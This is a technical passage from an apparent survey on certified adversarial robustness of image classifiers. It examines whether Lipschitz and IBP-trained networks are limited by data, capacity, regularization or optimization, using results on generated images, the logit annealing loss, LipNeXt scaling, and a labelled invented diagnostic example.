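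The fixed length of training is part of the explanation. A LOT network draws 35,000 generated images per epoch for 200 epochs, or 7 million in total, so it cannot use every image in a set of 10 million. With a set of 1 million, it trains on each image about seven times, and this repetition seems to do no harm. Altstidl and colleagues suggest that the number of images stops mattering once it is large enough to close the generalization gap, and 1 million was enough for that.

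The gain is also much smaller than we would expect from the curve for real images. Going from 50,000 images to 1.05 million is about 4.4 doublings. At 5 points per doubling, certified accuracy would rise by 22 points, but LOT gained less than 5. At that rate, a million generated images helped roughly as much as doubling the real dataset with another 50,000 images.

Prach and Lampert tested whether their curve continues with up to 1 million generated images. They kept the number of passes at 3,000, so computation grew with the data this time. Certified accuracy kept rising for every model, but the gains eventually shrank for the 1-Lipschitz networks, whose size stayed fixed. Prach and Lampert suspect that the lower quality of generated images contributed to this. Quality is unlikely to be the main reason, because randomized smoothing continued to improve strongly on the same images. It seems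 more likely that the 1-Lipschitz networks were too small for the larger dataset or that their training made poor use of it.

Training time matters more once the extra images are there. Certified accuracy for the largest LOT network developed as follows:

| Epochs | Real images only | Best with generated images |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 64.53% | 67.58% |
| 400 | 64.47% | 68.66% |
| 600 | 64.39% | 69.05% |

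With only the real images, tripling the training time achieved nothing. With generated images it added 1.5 points.

### Does the generalization gap predict the gain?

If a lack of data limits a network, extra images should help most where training accuracy is furthest above test accuracy. Altstidl and colleagues checked this by plotting each network's gain in certified accuracy against its clean generalization gap before they added generated images. Networks with larger gaps gained more. The lines fitted to each architecture had similar slopes but different heights, so the gap alone does not predict the gain of an unfamiliar architecture.

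This is some of the best evidence that Lipschitz networks are short of data, but the correlation is probably somewhat weaker than it looks. The points are not independent, because each original network appears three times, once for each amount of generated data. Also, if a network does badly on the test set by chance, both its gap and its later improvement look larger. Results differ by 0.5 to 1 point between random seeds, so this effect alone could produce some correlation, but not the large differences between SortNet with and without dropout.

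The plot also uses the clean gap, though the certified gap would be more relevant. The two can differ greatly, because a network may classify new images almost as well as its training images but with much smaller margins.

After training with generated images, all four architectures had almost no clean gap. By the identity from the first section, almost all of their remaining clean error must be training error. The best LOT network misclassifies 18.6% of the test images and the best SortNet about 45%, so each presumably misclassifies almost as large a share of its training images. These networks now have enough data for their size and underfit the larger dataset, as one would expect if Prach and Lampert are right that larger networks become useful as the data grow.

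### When dropout stops helping

SortNet shows how too little data can lead people to choose a restriction that then looks like the cause of the problem. The table gives certified test accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a max-norm radius of 8/255.

| SortNet | Real images only | With 1 million | With 5 million | With 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 3,000 epochs | 39.72% | 41.23% | 40.35% | 41.32% |
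| No dropout, 3,000 epochs | 37.44% | 41.51% | 41.71% | 41.41% |
| Dropout, 6,000 epochs | 39.05% | 40.70% | 40.23% | 40.65% |
| No dropout, 6,000 epochs | 36.50% | 41.76% | 41.52% | 41.78% |

Dropout helps when training uses only real images. Removing it lowers certified accuracy by 2.3 points at 3,000 epochs and roughly triples the clean generalization gap given in the third section, which is ordinary overfitting. With generated images, the network without dropout scores higher in all six comparisons, by 0.9 points on average. Several of these differences are small enough to be noise, but noise alone would be unlikely to produce six differences in the same direction.

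Adding images and removing dropout together raised certified accuracy by 2 points. The network with dropout and only real images has low accuracy on the training images and a gap of just 4 points. According to the table of predictions in the first section, such a network is over-regularized and more data would hardly help it. It is over-regularized, but its designers used dropout because they had too few images, and having more images made it possible to remove the dropout.

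A small generalization gap therefore does not rule out a shortage of data, as Mao, Balauca and Vechev's work with L1 penalties already suggested. To check for one, the experimenter has to relax the regularization and see whether the gap grows.

But dropout explains only a small part of SortNet's error. The best network, trained without dropout and with 10 million generated images, still fails to certify 58% of the test images. Its clean gap is also small, so most of this error must come from something that neither dropout nor generated images affect, such as the architecture, the loss or the optimisation.

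### Larger gains at the Euclidean radius

Later work on Lipschitz networks reports larger gains from generated images. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, varied the mixture of real and generated images for a single architecture. Certified accuracy at 36/255 was as follows:

| Real to generated images in a batch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
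| Real only | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| 1 : 1 | 76.5% | 48.5% |
| 1 : 2 | 77.1% | 49.2% |
| 1 : 3 | 78.1% | 50.1% |
| Generated only | 75.4% | 47.6% |

The best mixture of real and generated images added 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.1 on CIFAR-100. Generated images alone were much better than real ones alone. Altstidl and colleagues saw the same with ℓ∞-dist Net and a small LOT network.

In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced BRONet, a network whose layers preserve distances exactly. They trained both BRONet and LiResNet, the architecture of Hu, Leino and colleagues, with and without generated images. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson provide a similar pair of runs for the LipNeXt network with 256 million weights. Each cell in the next table gives the accuracy without generated images, then the accuracy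 with them.

| Network and dataset | Weights | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, CIFAR-10 | 83 million | 81.0 → 87.0 | 69.8 → 78.1 | 42.9 → 53.1 |
| BRONet, CIFAR-10 | 68 million | 81.6 → 87.2 | 70.6 → 78.3 | 42.5 → 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0 → 88.2 | 73.2 → 79.2 | 43.3 → 54.9 |
| BRONet, CIFAR-100 | 68 million | 54.3 → 61.6 | 40.2 → 49.1 | 20.3 → 27.2 |
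| LipNeXt, CIFAR-100 | 256 million | 57.4 → 62.1 | 44.1 → 51.2 | 22.2 → 27.5 |
| BRONet, ImageNet | 86 million | 49.3 → 52.3 | 37.6 → 40.7 | 19.6 → 21.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the generated images add 6 to 8 points at 36/255 and 10 to 12 points at 108/255. The larger gain at the larger radius is consistent with robustness at larger radii requiring more examples. BRONet gains less on ImageNet, which has over a million real training images, but Lai and colleagues also added only 2 million generated images there.

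Hu, Hu and Fredrikson report their highest CIFAR-10 figures, 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255, for a 512-million-weight LipNeXt network trained with generated images. They don't report results for this network without the images, so the images' contribution is unknown. The network's certified accuracy is 2.5 points higher than that of the 256-million-weight network, which was also trained with generated images.

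These runs also help to settle the third section's question of whether the small dataset limited the larger network. With real images only, increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million weights lowered its certified accuracy at 72/255 and 108/255. With generated images, increasing it from 256 to 512 million weights raised certified accuracy slightly at both radii, from 68.0% to 68.6% and from 54.9% to 55.8%. The two comparisons use different network sizes, but the results fit the claim that the dataset was the limit.

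### What else changed in these runs?

The paired runs of Lai and colleagues use the same architecture and number of epochs, but they differ in more than the images. Every CIFAR-10 batch contains 256 real pictures, and the runs with generated images add 768 generated ones, so each of their training steps processes four times as many images. Lai and colleagues also removed weight decay, a penalty on large weights, from these runs because it no longer helped. SortNet's dropout follows the same pattern.

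The additional computation probably explains little of the gain. Tripling the amount of training on real images did not improve LOT and barely improved GloroNet. But the larger batches may help the network use the generated images. This could partly explain why these gains exceed those of Altstidl and colleagues, who kept computation fixed.

Filtering generated images can also bring in outside data. A generator sometimes produces an image that doesn't match the class it was given, so the image is mislabeled. Hu, Leino and colleagues therefore scored every generated image with a classifier and discarded the 20% for which it gave the intended class the lowest probability. That classifier was pretrained on 940 million images from outside the dataset, and only its last layer was fitted to CIFAR-10. The selection therefore draws on far more than CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, even though no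 outside image enters the training set. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson use the generated images released by this group, so the same reservation applies to their 81.7%.

The filter appears to have little effect on CIFAR-10. In tests by Hu, Leino and colleagues with equal numbers of real and generated images, filtering raised certified accuracy by 0.3 points with an older diffusion model and 0.4 with a newer one. On CIFAR-100, where the generator must distinguish 100 classes, it added 1.1 and 1.2 points. Most of the gain would therefore remain without any outside data. The results of Altstidl and colleagues support this, since they picked their 1 million images at random from the 5 million to avoid selection by a classifier.

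### Are generated images really more data?

Images from a generator contain no information about real cats or trucks beyond what its training pictures and design provide, so a million of them cannot replace a million new photographs. If they still raise certified accuracy, either the original 50,000 pictures contained useful information that the network did not learn from them directly, or the generator's design supplied it.

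One can also use the diffusion model itself as the classifier. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, add noise to a picture and let the model reconstruct it once for each possible class. The class that leads to the smallest reconstruction error wins. Combined with randomized smoothing, this certifies 82.2% of CIFAR-10 test images at a Euclidean radius of 0.25, with 91.2% clean accuracy and no extra data. For comparison, the network of Hu, Leino and colleagues certifies 69.5% at that radius, even with generated images. (The smoothing guarantee is statistical and takes much more computation per picture.)

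This supports Prach's point in the previous section that the same 50,000 images allow better models. The sample complexity theorems prove that every algorithm needs at least a certain number of examples. The experiments with generated images show a weaker kind of data shortage, in which one particular way of training needs more examples than CIFAR-10 provides.

Hu, Leino and colleagues offer a different explanation, under which the gains would be evidence of underfitting. They observe that training accuracy rises faster on generated images and conclude that these are easier to classify on average. In their view, a Lipschitz network has little capacity and wastes much of it on memorising outliers and images near the boundary between classes. Adding generated images reduces the share of such images in the training set, which leaves more capacity for learning a robust boundary.

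The correlation found by Altstidl and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the idea that generated images help mainly by relieving underfitting. If they did, the networks that fit their training data worst should gain the most. But SortNet with dropout fits its training images worse than SortNet without it, and it gained much less. Hu, Leino and colleagues also attribute the lower accuracy with generated images alone to overfitting, which would be odd if limited capacity were the only problem.

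Their explanation could still account for part of the gain. The generated images are both easier and far more numerous than the real ones, and training on exactly 50,000 of them would separate the effects of these two differences. If the network still did better than with the 50,000 real images, the number of images could not be the reason. Hu, Leino and colleagues do not report such a run.

### ReLU networks

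No known experiment has trained a ReLU network on generated images with IBP or one of its weakened versions. Altstidl and colleagues tested only Lipschitz networks. This leaves the same gap in the evidence as the lack of an experiment on subsets of real images.

Results for other methods at a max-norm radius of 8/255 differ widely. SortNet gained about 2 points from generated images. Adversarial training gained about 7 from the photographs of Carmon and colleagues, and has gained much more since. Brau and colleagues report that the best adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 used 300 million different generated images and withstands attacks on 74% of the test pictures. They also cite an estimate that reaching the expected ceiling of about 90% would take roughly a billion times as much computation. Large amounts of data can therefore greatly improve robustness when the training method imposes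 no bound. Whether an IBP-trained network could use that much data depends on how well it already fits its training images.

Judging by the L1 penalties in the third section, generated images should allow a weaker penalty and raise certified accuracy at 2/255. They should help less at 8/255, where the best certified networks had no penalty. The experiment would take little more compute than ordinary training if generated images replaced 70% of each batch, as they did for SortNet. The experimenter would have to retune the weight of the IBP loss, as with the subsets.

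## Do larger or less constrained models do better?

Larger 1-Lipschitz networks certify more ImageNet images without extra training data. On CIFAR-10, quadrupling the number of weights raises certified accuracy by 2 points at the usual Euclidean radius of 36/255 but lowers it at larger radii. Loosening the Lipschitz limit helps at first, but loosening it further reduces certified accuracy to almost zero. Networks trained with IBP-based losses gain at most a few points from extra width at a max-norm radius of 2/255, and less at 8/255.

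### Do 1-Lipschitz networks lack capacity?

Lai and colleagues argue that 1-Lipschitz networks have too little capacity to give every training picture a large lead. Their argument uses the ramp loss, which is 1 for a misclassified picture and falls in a straight line to 0 as the correct class's lead grows from 0 to a chosen value c. They show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

training ramp loss ≥ test error − 2R − 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

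where n is the number of training pictures and R is the Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses that the networks can produce. For L-Lipschitz networks,

R ≤ (L/c) · (average length of the input vectors)

A small L therefore keeps R small, and with a small R the training loss cannot be far below the test error.

This is a standard generalization bound with its terms rearranged. Low complexity guarantees a small gap between training and test performance, so the bound forces the training loss to be high only when the test error is high. It doesn't explain why the test error would be high. Prach and Lampert's 1-Lipschitz network also has a 31-point gap between training and test certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, which suggests that its complexity isn't low in this sense.

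The bound is also far too loose to matter on CIFAR-10. The average input length is about 28 if we again take a mid-grey image as typical. With L = 1 and c = 0.2, R can be as large as 140, but the ramp loss never exceeds 1, so the inequality allows a training loss of zero. For a network with 18.4% test error, like BRONet, the inequality would rule out a training loss of zero only if c exceeded 300, and Lai and colleagues saw no training image with a lead above 2.

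Béthune and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their 1-Lipschitz network memorised random labels for CIFAR-100 with only two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, about 4 million weights in total. With a cross-entropy loss, it fitted 99.9% of the training pictures and certified 38% of them at 36/255. With a loss that penalises every lead below a target, it certified 91%.

So even a small 1-Lipschitz network has enough capacity to fit 50,000 images in 100 classes robustly at this radius. The underfitting that Hu and colleagues report on CIFAR-100 is therefore more likely to come from how the networks were trained. Lai and colleagues reduced the capacity of BRONet's layers on Tiny ImageNet to limit overfitting.

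### The logit annealing loss

Capacity can still be scarce in practice, because networks usually train on augmented pictures and for a limited time. Lai and colleagues therefore studied how the loss distributes leads among the training pictures. Some earlier 1-Lipschitz networks used certificate regularization, which subtracts γ·max(m, 0) from the cross-entropy, where m is the correct class's lead and γ is a constant. Once a picture is classified correctly, this term lowers the loss by γ for every further unit of lead, however large the lead already is. Training then keeps enlarging leads that are already safe, which leaves less capacity for other pictures. The term also switches on abruptly at m = 0, which makes training less stable.

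Their replacement, the logit annealing loss, is

loss = −T · (1 − p)^β · ln(p)

where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class after subtracting an offset ξ from that class's score and dividing all scores by T. The factor (1 − p)^β shrinks quickly as p approaches 1, so pictures with large leads stop influencing training. Lai and colleagues use T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5.

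The next table shows how fast each loss falls as the lead grows in a two-class problem. The middle column uses the same T and ξ as logit annealing but sets β to 0.

| Lead | Certificate regularization, γ = 0.5 | Offset and temperature only | Logit annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| just above 0 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.0004 |

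With certificate regularization, an image classified correctly by a margin of 3 still influences training about half as much as one that is barely correct, whereas it has practically no influence with logit annealing.

On CIFAR-100, logit annealing raised the median certified radius to 0.284, compared with 0.258 for plain cross-entropy and 0.275 for certificate regularization. Lai and colleagues also compared logit annealing with cross-entropy on a small ten-layer network. Each cell gives test accuracy with cross-entropy, then with logit annealing.

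| Dataset | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.5 → 76.9 | 62.1 → 63.4 | 29.2 → 32.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.5 → 48.6 | 34.1 → 35.4 | 14.4 → 16.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 38.0 → 39.4 | 26.3 → 28.1 | 10.3 → 11.6 |

At 36/255, the new loss helps more on larger datasets, as one would expect if it made better use of scarce capacity. At 108/255, the gain in points is largest on CIFAR-10, which doesn't fit their conclusion that the loss helps more on larger datasets. On ImageNet, the loss raised the certified accuracy of LiResNet at 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%. It made little difference for the larger BRONet on CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy went from 70.2% to 70.6% at 36/255 and from 43.0% to 42.5% at 108/255.

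Much of logit annealing's gain over cross-entropy could come from the offset and the temperature rather than the annealing itself. When Lai and colleagues varied β from 1 to 7 on CIFAR-100, certified accuracy at 36/255 stayed between 35.5% and 35.7%, and they don't report a run with β = 0. Replacing certificate regularization with logit annealing added 0 to 1.1 points at 36/255, depending on the network and dataset.

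### How steep may the network be?

The temperature matters because a 1-Lipschitz network can only produce small leads, and ordinary cross-entropy hardly distinguishes a small lead from a tie. Take two training pictures in a two-class problem, and suppose the Lipschitz limit leaves only two possible outcomes. In the first, the correct class leads by 0.2 on both pictures, just enough for a certificate at 36/255. In the second, it leads by 1 on one picture and trails by 0.2 on the other. If τ is the number that multiplies the scores, the loss on each picture is ln(1 + e^(−τm)), and the totals are:

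| τ | Leads of 0.2 and 0.2 | Leads of 1 and −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 1.19 |

At τ = 1 the second outcome has the lower loss, so training will misclassify a picture that the network could have certified. At τ = 4 the first outcome wins. (Lai and colleagues divide by T instead, so a low T has the same effect as a high τ.)

A very high temperature causes the opposite problem. At τ = 256, a lead of 0.02 brings the loss down to 0.006, so enlarging the lead to 0.2 can lower the loss only slightly further. This is probably why the network with random labels certified only 38% of its training pictures with cross-entropy at this temperature.

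Multiplying the scores of a 1-Lipschitz network by τ gives a τ-Lipschitz network with the same predictions and certificates. One can therefore set τ to 1 and vary the Lipschitz limit L instead. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) did this with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. The last column of the table gives the share of test pictures on which the network withstood attacks at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, which is more than three times 36/255.

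| L | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Under attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |

Raising L from 1 to 4 increases all three figures with the same pictures and architecture, so the network with L = 1 was over-regularized. Above 4, clean accuracy keeps rising but certified accuracy falls sharply. Most of that fall comes from the certificate failing. At L = 128, the network withstands attacks on a third of the pictures at the larger radius, but the certificate covers fewer than 1% at the smaller one.

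Chiron and colleagues also propose a way to choose L automatically. After every pass through the data, their method checks on held-out pictures whether the network's stated probabilities match how often it is right. If the network is overconfident, the method lowers L, and if it is underconfident, the method raises L. On CIFAR-10 it settled at the following limits:

| Training pictures | L | L/√n |
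|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 0.16 |
| 5,000 | 12.9 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 15.7 | 0.16 |
| 25,000 | 27.1 | 0.17 |
| 50,000 | 34.7 | 0.16 |

Chiron and colleagues attribute the lower limits to the task being simpler with fewer pictures. The last column suggests another explanation, because L grows almost exactly with the square root of the number of pictures n, and the generalization bounds they cite depend on L/√n. With more data, a network can apparently be steeper without becoming overconfident on new pictures. By this criterion, keeping L fixed while adding data would increasingly over-regularize the network.

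However, the criterion concerns calibration and doesn't maximise certified accuracy. With all 50,000 pictures, the calibrated network certifies 34.5% of the test pictures on average, compared with 62.1% for L = 4. When Chiron and colleagues added an offset of 3 to the loss, the calibrated network certified 63.1%, with 76.9% clean accuracy.

### How LipNeXt gets to a billion weights

Until recently it was hard to test whether much larger 1-Lipschitz networks do better, because they took too long to train. Most of these networks use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. An ordinary gradient step makes such a matrix slightly non-orthogonal, so earlier designs computed a new orthogonal matrix from unconstrained weights at every step. LipNeXt, the network of Hu and colleagues, instead multiplies the current matrix X by a small rotation:

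X ← X · exp(A)

The matrix A comes from the gradient and satisfies Aᵀ = −A, which makes exp(A) a rotation. Large networks train with small steps, so A is small and I + A + A²/2 usually approximates exp(A) well. The approximation errors add up, and Hu and colleagues remove them once per pass through the data by replacing X with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

LipNeXt also has no convolutions. A filter that averages two neighbouring pixels turns the pattern +1, −1, +1, −1 into zeros, the same output it gives for a blank picture. Hu and colleagues prove that a filter on a single channel, with the picture's edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the picture and flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, with a sixteenth of all channels moving in each of four directions,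 and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. On CIFAR-10 this gives 73.2% certified accuracy at 36/255, compared with 53.6% without any shifts and 67.4% when every channel shifts.

These changes mean training takes much less computation. One pass through ImageNet on eight graphics cards takes 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt network with a billion weights, and 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million.

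### What does the extra size bring?

Hu and colleagues tested 32-layer networks of different widths on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, without generated images. They used a radius of 1 in the Euclidean norm.

| Width | Weights | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | about 130 million | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 512 million | 48.5% | 28.2% |
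| 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |

Each doubling of the number of weights adds 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy, and the gains don't shrink, so the smaller networks were too small for this dataset.

Depth seems to matter less. At a width of 2,048, going from 8 to 32 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, but 64 layers gave only 26.9% and 128 layers 26.8%. The 128-layer figure is uncertain because Hu and colleagues report 28.9% for the same network in another comparison, of networks with a billion weights each. If 28.9% is right, accuracy was still rising with depth at 128 layers. In the billion-weight comparison, 32 layers worked best.

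On the full ImageNet dataset, increasing a network from 1 to 2 billion weights raised certified accuracy from 40.3% to 41.2% at radius 36/255, and from 21.1% to 22.4% at radius 1. BRONet reaches 37.6% at radius 36/255, or 40.7% with 2 million generated images. The 2-billion-weight network is more than twenty times as large as BRONet and improved on plain BRONet slightly more than the generated images did, although its different architecture may account for some of that gain.

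The same increase from 64 to 256 million weights had different effects on smaller datasets. The table shows the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, without generated images.

| Dataset | Training pictures | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | +3.5 | +2.0 | −0.4 | −2.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | +4.1 | +2.8 | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100,000 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +4.1 | +2.8 |

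Even larger networks lost certified accuracy until they were trained with generated images. On the 400 ImageNet classes, which contain about half a million images, the same increase added 3.3 points at radius 1.

Size seems to limit these networks when they have many training images, and lack of data seems to limit them when they have few. But the number of images can't be the only factor, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number and the larger network does better on CIFAR-100 at every radius. The task is harder with 100 classes, so a small network may run out of capacity sooner.

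Image size also complicates the comparison between datasets. At the usual 224 × 224 pixels, an ImageNet image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR image, so a Euclidean radius of 1 on ImageNet allows about the same change per value as a radius of 0.14, or 36/255, on CIFAR. Larger models also did better on CIFAR-10 at that radius. The difference between the datasets is therefore smaller than it appears from the two radii. Measuring the effect of dataset size alone would require subsets of ImageNet at a fixed resolution.

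### Wider networks trained with IBP

In the width experiments from the second section, doubling the width of a ReLU network added at most 1.2 points of certified test accuracy, although certified training accuracy kept rising in much wider networks. Extra width therefore helps these networks fit their training images, but little of the improvement carries over to new ones.

The five-layer networks of Balauca, Müller and colleagues gained more from extra width at 2/255. Certified test accuracy rose by 2.6 points with MTL-IBP and by 4.4 with the smoothed CROWN bound. The same extra width helped more with the tighter bound, as one would expect if the interval loss prevents a network from using some of its capacity. But this comparison covers only one pair of networks and one radius.

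At 8/255, the number of neurons is unlikely to be the main restriction, since adversarial training finds a more robust classifier with the standard seven-layer architecture. But a network that IBP can certify may need to be much wider than one that is merely robust, and doubling the width once is a weak test of that.

### Is capacity the bottleneck?

Prach and Lampert base their claim that capacity is not the current bottleneck on CIFAR-10, where their 1-Lipschitz networks fitted the training images almost perfectly. LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 results are compatible with this claim. At 36/255, doubling the number of weights in LipNeXt added about 1 point each time, while each doubling of the data added about 5 points for Prach and Lampert's networks.

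Even there, better layers, losses and optimisation can evidently improve results without more data. Prach and Lampert's network certifies 62% of the test pictures, and the smaller LipNeXt network certifies 71.2% after training on the same 50,000. At 5 points per doubling, it would take almost two doublings of the dataset to gain as much from data alone. The number of weights probably explains little of the difference, since Hu and colleagues list two older networks with 236 million weights that certify only 64.4% and 64.8%.

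On ImageNet, every increase in width raised certified accuracy, so the claim doesn't extend to that dataset. Prach and Lampert expected larger models to become useful once the training set was a few orders of magnitude larger, but they already help on ImageNet, which has only about 25 times as many images as CIFAR-10.

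## How can one test which explanation holds for a given network?

A researcher can measure how well the trained network fits its training images, then retrain it several times, changing one thing each time. For a seven-layer ReLU network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with three runs per setting, this should take about two weeks on one graphics card, based on the running times that Mao, Balauca and Vechev report for MTL-IBP.

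### Measuring the finished network

The researcher freezes the weights and runs the network on test images and a random sample of training images, with augmentation and dropout off because both would exaggerate any underfitting. Accuracies logged during training are unsuitable for the same reason. Both sets of images need the same verifier and time limit, and the same machine because the limit is in seconds.

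Every image then falls into one of four groups:

- misclassified: the network gets even the unmodified image wrong
- broken: the network is right, but an attack finds a perturbation that changes its answer
- certified: the verifier proves the answer correct
- undecided: the attack finds nothing and the verifier proves nothing

Certified accuracy is the third share, and accuracy under attack is the sum of the third and fourth shares. The true robust accuracy lies between them. The identity from the first section splits certified test error into training error and the generalization gap.

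A sample of 2,000 training images is enough to start with. If certified accuracy is near 40%, the estimate has a standard error of 1.1 points. Certifying the sample takes about 15 hours for an MTL-IBP network at 2/255.

### Changing one thing at a time

The first test is to halve the weight of the bound, which is α in MTL-IBP and λ in SABR. If certified accuracy rises on both training and test images, the bound was over-regularizing the network. If accuracy under attack rises while certified accuracy falls, the network may have become more robust but harder to verify, so the fall is not evidence against over-regularization.

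The researcher next sets the L1 penalty, weight decay and dropout to zero, each in a separate run. Another run, without augmentation, tests whether the network can fit the plain training images.

A researcher can test whether more data would help by training on a quarter, half and all of the images, with the same number of training steps each time, and checking whether test accuracy is still rising at the full size. Doubling the width tests capacity, but a gain doesn't rule out the bound as the cause, since the bound itself can make the extra neurons necessary.

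The last group of changes concerns optimization. One can train for twice as many epochs, use another learning-rate schedule, or start from different weights. These changes can matter even for a well-tuned network. Altstidl and colleagues changed only the learning-rate schedule of LOT, one of their 1-Lipschitz networks, and gained up to 1.12 points.

One more measurement can separate failed optimization from over-regularization. Suppose one of the changes has produced a network with the same architecture and higher certified training accuracy. The researcher computes the original training loss, including any penalties, for the new network. If the loss is higher than for the original network, the problem is the loss itself, because it is lower for the worse network, as with the IBP loss and the toy network from the first section. If the loss is lower, the optimizer missed a better solution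 to the original training problem.

| Finished network | Change and result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Low certified training accuracy, small gap | A weaker bound raises certified accuracy on training and test images | The bound over-regularizes |
| Low certified training accuracy, small gap | Removing a penalty raises only training accuracy; removing it and adding data raises test accuracy too | Too few examples, hidden by the penalty |
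| Low certified training accuracy, small gap | A wider network raises both accuracies, a weaker bound doesn't | Too little capacity |
| Low certified training accuracy, any gap | Longer training, another schedule or another start reaches a clearly lower value of the same loss | Failed or unfinished optimization |
| High certified training accuracy, large gap | More data raises test accuracy | Too few examples |
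| Many undecided images | A longer time limit or a stronger attack settles many of them | The verifier |

For the test in the optimization row, a run that reaches a lower loss proves that the first run failed to minimize the loss. If no run does, optimization may still have failed, because there may be a better solution that none of the runs found.

### An invented case

Suppose a researcher has trained a seven-layer network with MTL-IBP on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for radius 8/255, with a bound weight of 0.5. The numbers in this example are made up.

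The network classifies 60.0% of the training images and 54.0% of the test images correctly. It is certifiably correct on 41.0% of the training images and 35.0% of the test images. Another 0.8% of the training images and 1.0% of the test images are undecided.

The certified test error is therefore 65.0 points, of which 59.0 are training error and 6.0 are the gap. The undecided images hardly change this, since the gap in true robust accuracy is between 41.0 − 36.0 = 5.0 and 41.8 − 35.0 = 6.8 points, depending on how many of them are really robust. Nearly all of the error is training error, which rules out a simple shortage of data but leaves the bound, the penalty, the network's size and the optimizer as possible causes.

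The researcher then retrains the network with different changes and averages three runs for each.

| Change | Certified, training | Certified, test | Undecided, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 35.0% | 1.0% |
| No L1 penalty | 41.4% | 34.9% | 1.1% |
| Twice the width | 41.8% | 35.3% | 1.5% |
| Twice the epochs | 41.5% | 35.1% | 1.0% |
| Half the images | 42.5% | 33.9% | 0.9% |
| Half the bound weight | 47.0% | 35.5% | 3.0% |
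| Half the images, half the bound weight | 51.0% | 31.5% | 3.2% |

Changing the penalty, width or training length alters the results by less than a point in each case, so none of them is the main limit. Halving the bound weight raises certified training accuracy by 6 points, so the bound was preventing the network from fitting its training images. But test accuracy rises by only half a point, so the gap between training and test accuracy grows from 6.0 to 11.5 points.

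To check whether the optimizer is at fault, the researcher computes the original loss for both networks. It is 1.50 for the original network and 1.58 for the one with the weaker bound. The original network has the lower loss even though it certifies fewer training images, so the problem is the loss rather than the optimizer.

The last row shows why the gap grew. Going from 25,000 to 50,000 images adds 1.1 points of certified test accuracy with the original bound weight and 4.0 points with half that weight. The verifier's limits can't explain all of the 4.0-point gain. Even if all the undecided images were robust for the smaller training set and none were for the larger one, the gain would still be 35.5 − 34.7 = 0.8 points.

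So the bound limits this network, and a shortage of data would limit it almost as soon as the bound was relaxed. Varying only the data would have produced a nearly flat curve, suggesting that more images were useless, while varying only the bound would have shown no benefit on test images. The researcher should relax the bound and add images at the same time. At the lower weight, 53 points of training error still remain. To find their cause, the researcher would need to keep reducing the weight for as long as the undecided share stays small enough to interpret the results.

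Real networks show such interactions too. LOT and GloroNet, for example, gained more from longer training once Altstidl and colleagues added generated images. One should therefore change one thing at a time first, then try the changes that looked promising or suspicious in pairs.

### How much robustness goes unproved?

Some of the certified error comes from inputs on which the network is robust but the verifier runs out of time, and neither explanation covers this part. It is at most the share of inputs left undecided, which is accuracy under attack minus certified accuracy. Mao, Balauca and Vechev report both figures for each of their CIFAR-10 networks.

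| Method | Certified, 2/255 | Under attack, 2/255 | Undecided, 2/255 | Undecided, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 55.99% | 56.10% | 0.11% | 0.20% |
| CROWN-IBP | 57.11% | 57.28% | 0.17% | 0.18% |
| TAPS | 61.27% | 62.62% | 1.35% | 0.44% |
| STAPS | 64.21% | 66.09% | 1.88% | 0.43% |
| SABR | 63.61% | 65.56% | 1.95% | 0.77% |
| MTL-IBP | 64.41% | 67.69% | 3.28% | 0.61% |

At a perturbation radius of 8/255, the verifier can account for less than one percentage point of error. At 2/255, the share of inputs the verifier leaves undecided grows as the bound gets weaker, so certified accuracy may understate the benefit of weakening the bound. Going from IBP to MTL-IBP raises certified accuracy by 8.4 points and accuracy under attack by 11.6.

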